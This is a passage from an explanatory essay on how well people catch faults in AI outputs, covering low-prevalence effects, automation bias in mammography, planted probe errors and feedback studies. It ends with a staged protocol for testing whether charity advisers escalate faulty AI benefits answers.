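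Other differences between a test and real work can outweigh any extra care that higher stakes produce. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared how clinicians read mammograms (breast X-rays) when they thought they were doing their real job and when they knew they were in an experiment. They missed more cancers when they thought the work was real, probably because cancers were much rarer among those mammograms.

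### Rare faults are easier to miss

In that study, cancers were present in 1% of the cases that clinicians believed were real and 50% of those in the experiment. Missing more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an early laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target on a screen missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

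People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so part of the effect is that they need stronger evidence before they report one. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error. But in one condition, where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and groups did even worse because most members made the same mistake. Adding a second reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against a fault that few reviewers expect.

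Faults made up 22% to 67% of cases in three of the laboratory tests in the table, so those tests probably overstate how many faults people would catch at work. Older research on automation supports this. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

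The best-known test with an unrealistic error rate is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, which gave them a reason to trust it. They then read 40 more, 12 of them (30%) with wrong suggestions. The wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that AI systems in clinical use are wrong far less often, and that no patient's care depended on the study's readings.

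The AI's error rate also changes how much experience seems to matter. With 30% of suggestions wrong, very experienced readers were right about 71% of the time overall and inexperienced ones about 62%. If only 2% were wrong and readers behaved the same way, the figures would be 81.6% and 78.5%. A hospital looking only at overall accuracy would hardly see the gap between the two groups, even though inexperienced readers would still follow most of the bad advice.

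Newer experiments with AI confirm that wrong advice does harm, but they don't settle how much harm it does when it is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally meet. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, published in January 2026, reports several experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong, including in an experiment with few mismatched pairs, though having few mismatches doesn't necessarily mean having few AI errors. To isolate the effect of rarity,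 researchers would have to show everyone the same AI errors and vary how many other errors appeared alongside them.

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are used to measure, because they make faults more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with hardly any false alarms.

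In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the matching target. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work by making people expect that kind of target, and that they must closely resemble the real ones. A company that plants wrong deadlines may therefore make its staff better at spotting wrong deadlines, but the resulting score will overstate how well they spot anything else. Planting also isn't always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

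### Wariness after the first fault

A user who has just caught a fault may read the next few outputs more carefully. This also makes people look more alert in a test with many faults than they are at work. The programmers' wariness seemed to fade after a single correct task, though the evidence was weak.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another recent experiment, shows how easily researchers can mistake a difference between people for wariness. Participants stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the belief. Sometimes the AI contradicted a belief that a participant held very strongly, and the participant barely revised it. In the task after such an event, participants revised their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. People who seldom revise their beliefs produce more of these events in the first place, which can make the gap look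 like lost trust in the AI. After an adjustment for differences between people, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to 0.7, small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic avoided the problem by planting only one dangerous command per person, which meant it needed more than a thousand people. A tester with fewer participants can plant several faults but report the first one separately, since participants meet only that one before the test has given them a reason to be suspicious. The faults should also be of different kinds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers taking over from automated cars, warns that participants who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become highly practised at handling them.

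### What changed people's behaviour

Making the fault visible worked best. Programmers readily found the problem when the automatic checks failed and a comment named it. An organisation can apply this by having software compare the deadline in an AI answer with the one on the government page and highlight any difference. An adviser can then catch the fault without already being suspicious.

Feedback on earlier work also seemed to help the programmers, though practice could explain some of their improvement. The evidence from Nairobi, where Penda combined feedback with coaching and a more reliable tool, is stronger because it includes a comparison group. But it shows only that officers' work passed the AI's checks more often.

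Feedback is much less useful when people have to work out for themselves what it means. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on who recovered. Doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

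| | First experiment (105 doctors) | Second experiment (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Not very sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "not very sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

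Doctors kept following the labels and believed that the drug worked better for patients the AI had called sensitive. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Doctors who considered the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI in general more positively, were not clearly more influenced by the labels.

Some of this was understandable. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. By a rough calculation, about one doctor in six would see the two groups' recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more by chance alone. With so few patients, a doctor who initially trusted the labels had no strong reason to stop. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a system can be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar, and that participants probably assumed someone had already validated the AI.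 The participants were also recruited through a survey website and had no patient history to consult.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the second experiment, because random errors should mostly cancel out across 118 doctors. The doctors' own choices hid much of the evidence. They withheld the drug from only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw many patients recover after taking it and few recover without it. Advisers who nearly always accept the AI's answer are in the same position. They seldom find out what a supervisor would have changed, so someone has to collect the outcomes and tell them.

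Telling users about errors in advance may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment from April 2026 that used the same made-up disease with 175 students, found that a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they picked up. But AI errors can still mislead people who have had general training. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received advice with planted errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether it helped.

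At Duolingo, Belzak and colleagues found that reviewers rejected more alerts, both false and genuine, under the new guidelines. The guidelines still achieved more than Skitka did by telling people to verify an automated aid's output, possibly because Duolingo told reviewers what evidence to look for and what to do if they found none.

Seniority helped people catch faults in some tests, but it didn't make them more likely to ask for help. Advanced programmers and very experienced radiologists did better than beginners, but senior doctors on the mock ward asked for help less than half as often as juniors. Familiarity with AI didn't help in the way that knowing the job did, as programmers with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent faults than those with less.

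### A protocol for a benefits assistant

Suppose a charity with 120 advisers, some paid and some volunteers, wants to give them an AI assistant that answers questions about benefits. It can't afford to have supervisors check every answer indefinitely, so advisers will have to decide when to ask a supervisor. The charity could test the advisers in seven stages.

| Stage | What the charity does | What this can show | What it can't show |
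|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Lists the ways an answer could be wrong and the harm each could do | Which missed escalations matter most | How often advisers miss them |
| Early sessions | Watches six advisers think aloud with a prototype | Why people overlook or misread a fault | How common the problem is |
| Simulation | Gives 15 paid advisers and 15 volunteers a busy inbox and a supervisor to phone | Common failures, from noticing to handing over | How often they will happen in live work |
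| Randomised comparison | Shows 80 other advisers the same faults, among many other faults or few | How much performance drops when faults are rare | What advisers do with real clients |
| Supervised use | Has supervisors check every real answer while advisers record whether they would have asked | How often the AI is wrong, and whether advisers recognise its real faults | Whether they would ask unprompted |
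| Limited live use | Lets some advisers decide for themselves, with a few planted faults | Whether they ask, how quickly and how clearly | How they handle faults unlike the planted ones |
| Continuing audit | Has a specialist check a random sample of cases | How many real faults get through | Why advisers missed them, unless someone asks |

During the risk analysis, three benefits specialists should independently read a set of sample answers, seeing only what an adviser would see. For each answer, they decide whether an adviser should use it, look something up or ask a supervisor. The set should include wrong deadlines, rules for the wrong benefit, and answers that leave out an exception the client needs. It should also include correct answers that look odd, and a few correct answers in cases so unusual that a supervisor should see them anyway. If the specialists disagree about an answer,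 the charity can leave it out of the scoring but still use it to learn how advisers handle borderline cases.

The charity should set its pass marks at this point, before it has results to defend. For instance, it might keep checking every answer unless advisers correct or escalate at least 80% of the faults that could make a client lose their benefit. Corrections and escalations both protect the client, but the charity should record them separately. If an adviser replaces a wrong deadline with another wrong deadline, the client still receives a wrong answer.

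In the simulation, clients should be waiting and the supervisor should sometimes be slow to answer. Afterwards, the tester asks each adviser about every missed fault and every needless call. If several advisers say they didn't know they were allowed to phone, the charity can fix that in an afternoon. To test the supervisors too, the tester should record how many faults reach them and how many of those they correct.

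The randomised comparison measures the two distortions that make laboratory results look too good. Each of the 80 advisers handles 50 answers, and the 30th and 45th contain the same two faults for everyone. Half of the advisers see no other faults, while the other half see eight more among the first 29 answers, which gives them good reason to be wary by the 30th. Each group therefore provides 80 key cases, roughly enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%. If the advisers who saw few faults do much worse, the charity should base its plans on their results. Swapping the order of the two faults for half of each group would also show whether people do better on their second fault than on their first. A charity with only a dozen advisers could skip this stage, as long as it treats the sensitivity from its simulation as probably too high.

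Supervised use comes next because it is the first stage with real clients, and supervisors still catch mistakes before they do harm. It also shows which faults the assistant makes, which may differ from those the specialists imagined. If the assistant seldom gets deadlines wrong but often overlooks a client's immigration status, the charity should plant the second kind of fault from then on.

Planting faults in live advice is harder than planting them in Duolingo's exam reviews, where the test takers already had their results. In a face-to-face appointment, an adviser could read out a planted deadline before anyone could stop them. The charity should therefore plant faults only in draft replies to written enquiries, and get advisers' consent first. When an adviser presses "send", the software holds the message, points out the fault and asks for a correction. Over time, the charity should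 change the kinds of fault it plants, since the work of Becker and colleagues suggests that advisers will mainly get better at spotting the kinds they have already seen.

In the charity's audit, an AI judge could help to find wrong dates, but it could not replace the specialist, who would have to look for missing exceptions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges were particularly poor at noticing what a clinical note had left out, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made them good enough to use on single notes. People miss omissions too, but apparently no more often than other errors. In the test with draft replies, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of each kind.

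The audit should include some escalated cases, because a supervisor can fail to correct a fault. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in payments of SNAP, an American food benefit. It assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When the simulation combined AI flags with ordinary review, errors that staff failed to correct did more damage than errors the AI missed. This was because ordinary review could still catch the missed errors, but nobody rechecked flagged cases. The charity would have the same problem if everyone treated an escalated answer as safe. By this stage, though, it would have its own figure for how often supervisors correct a fault, so it wouldn't have to assume 80%.

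When the supplier updates the AI model, the charity should go back to supervised use for a few weeks, because advisers will have learned to look for the old version's mistakes.
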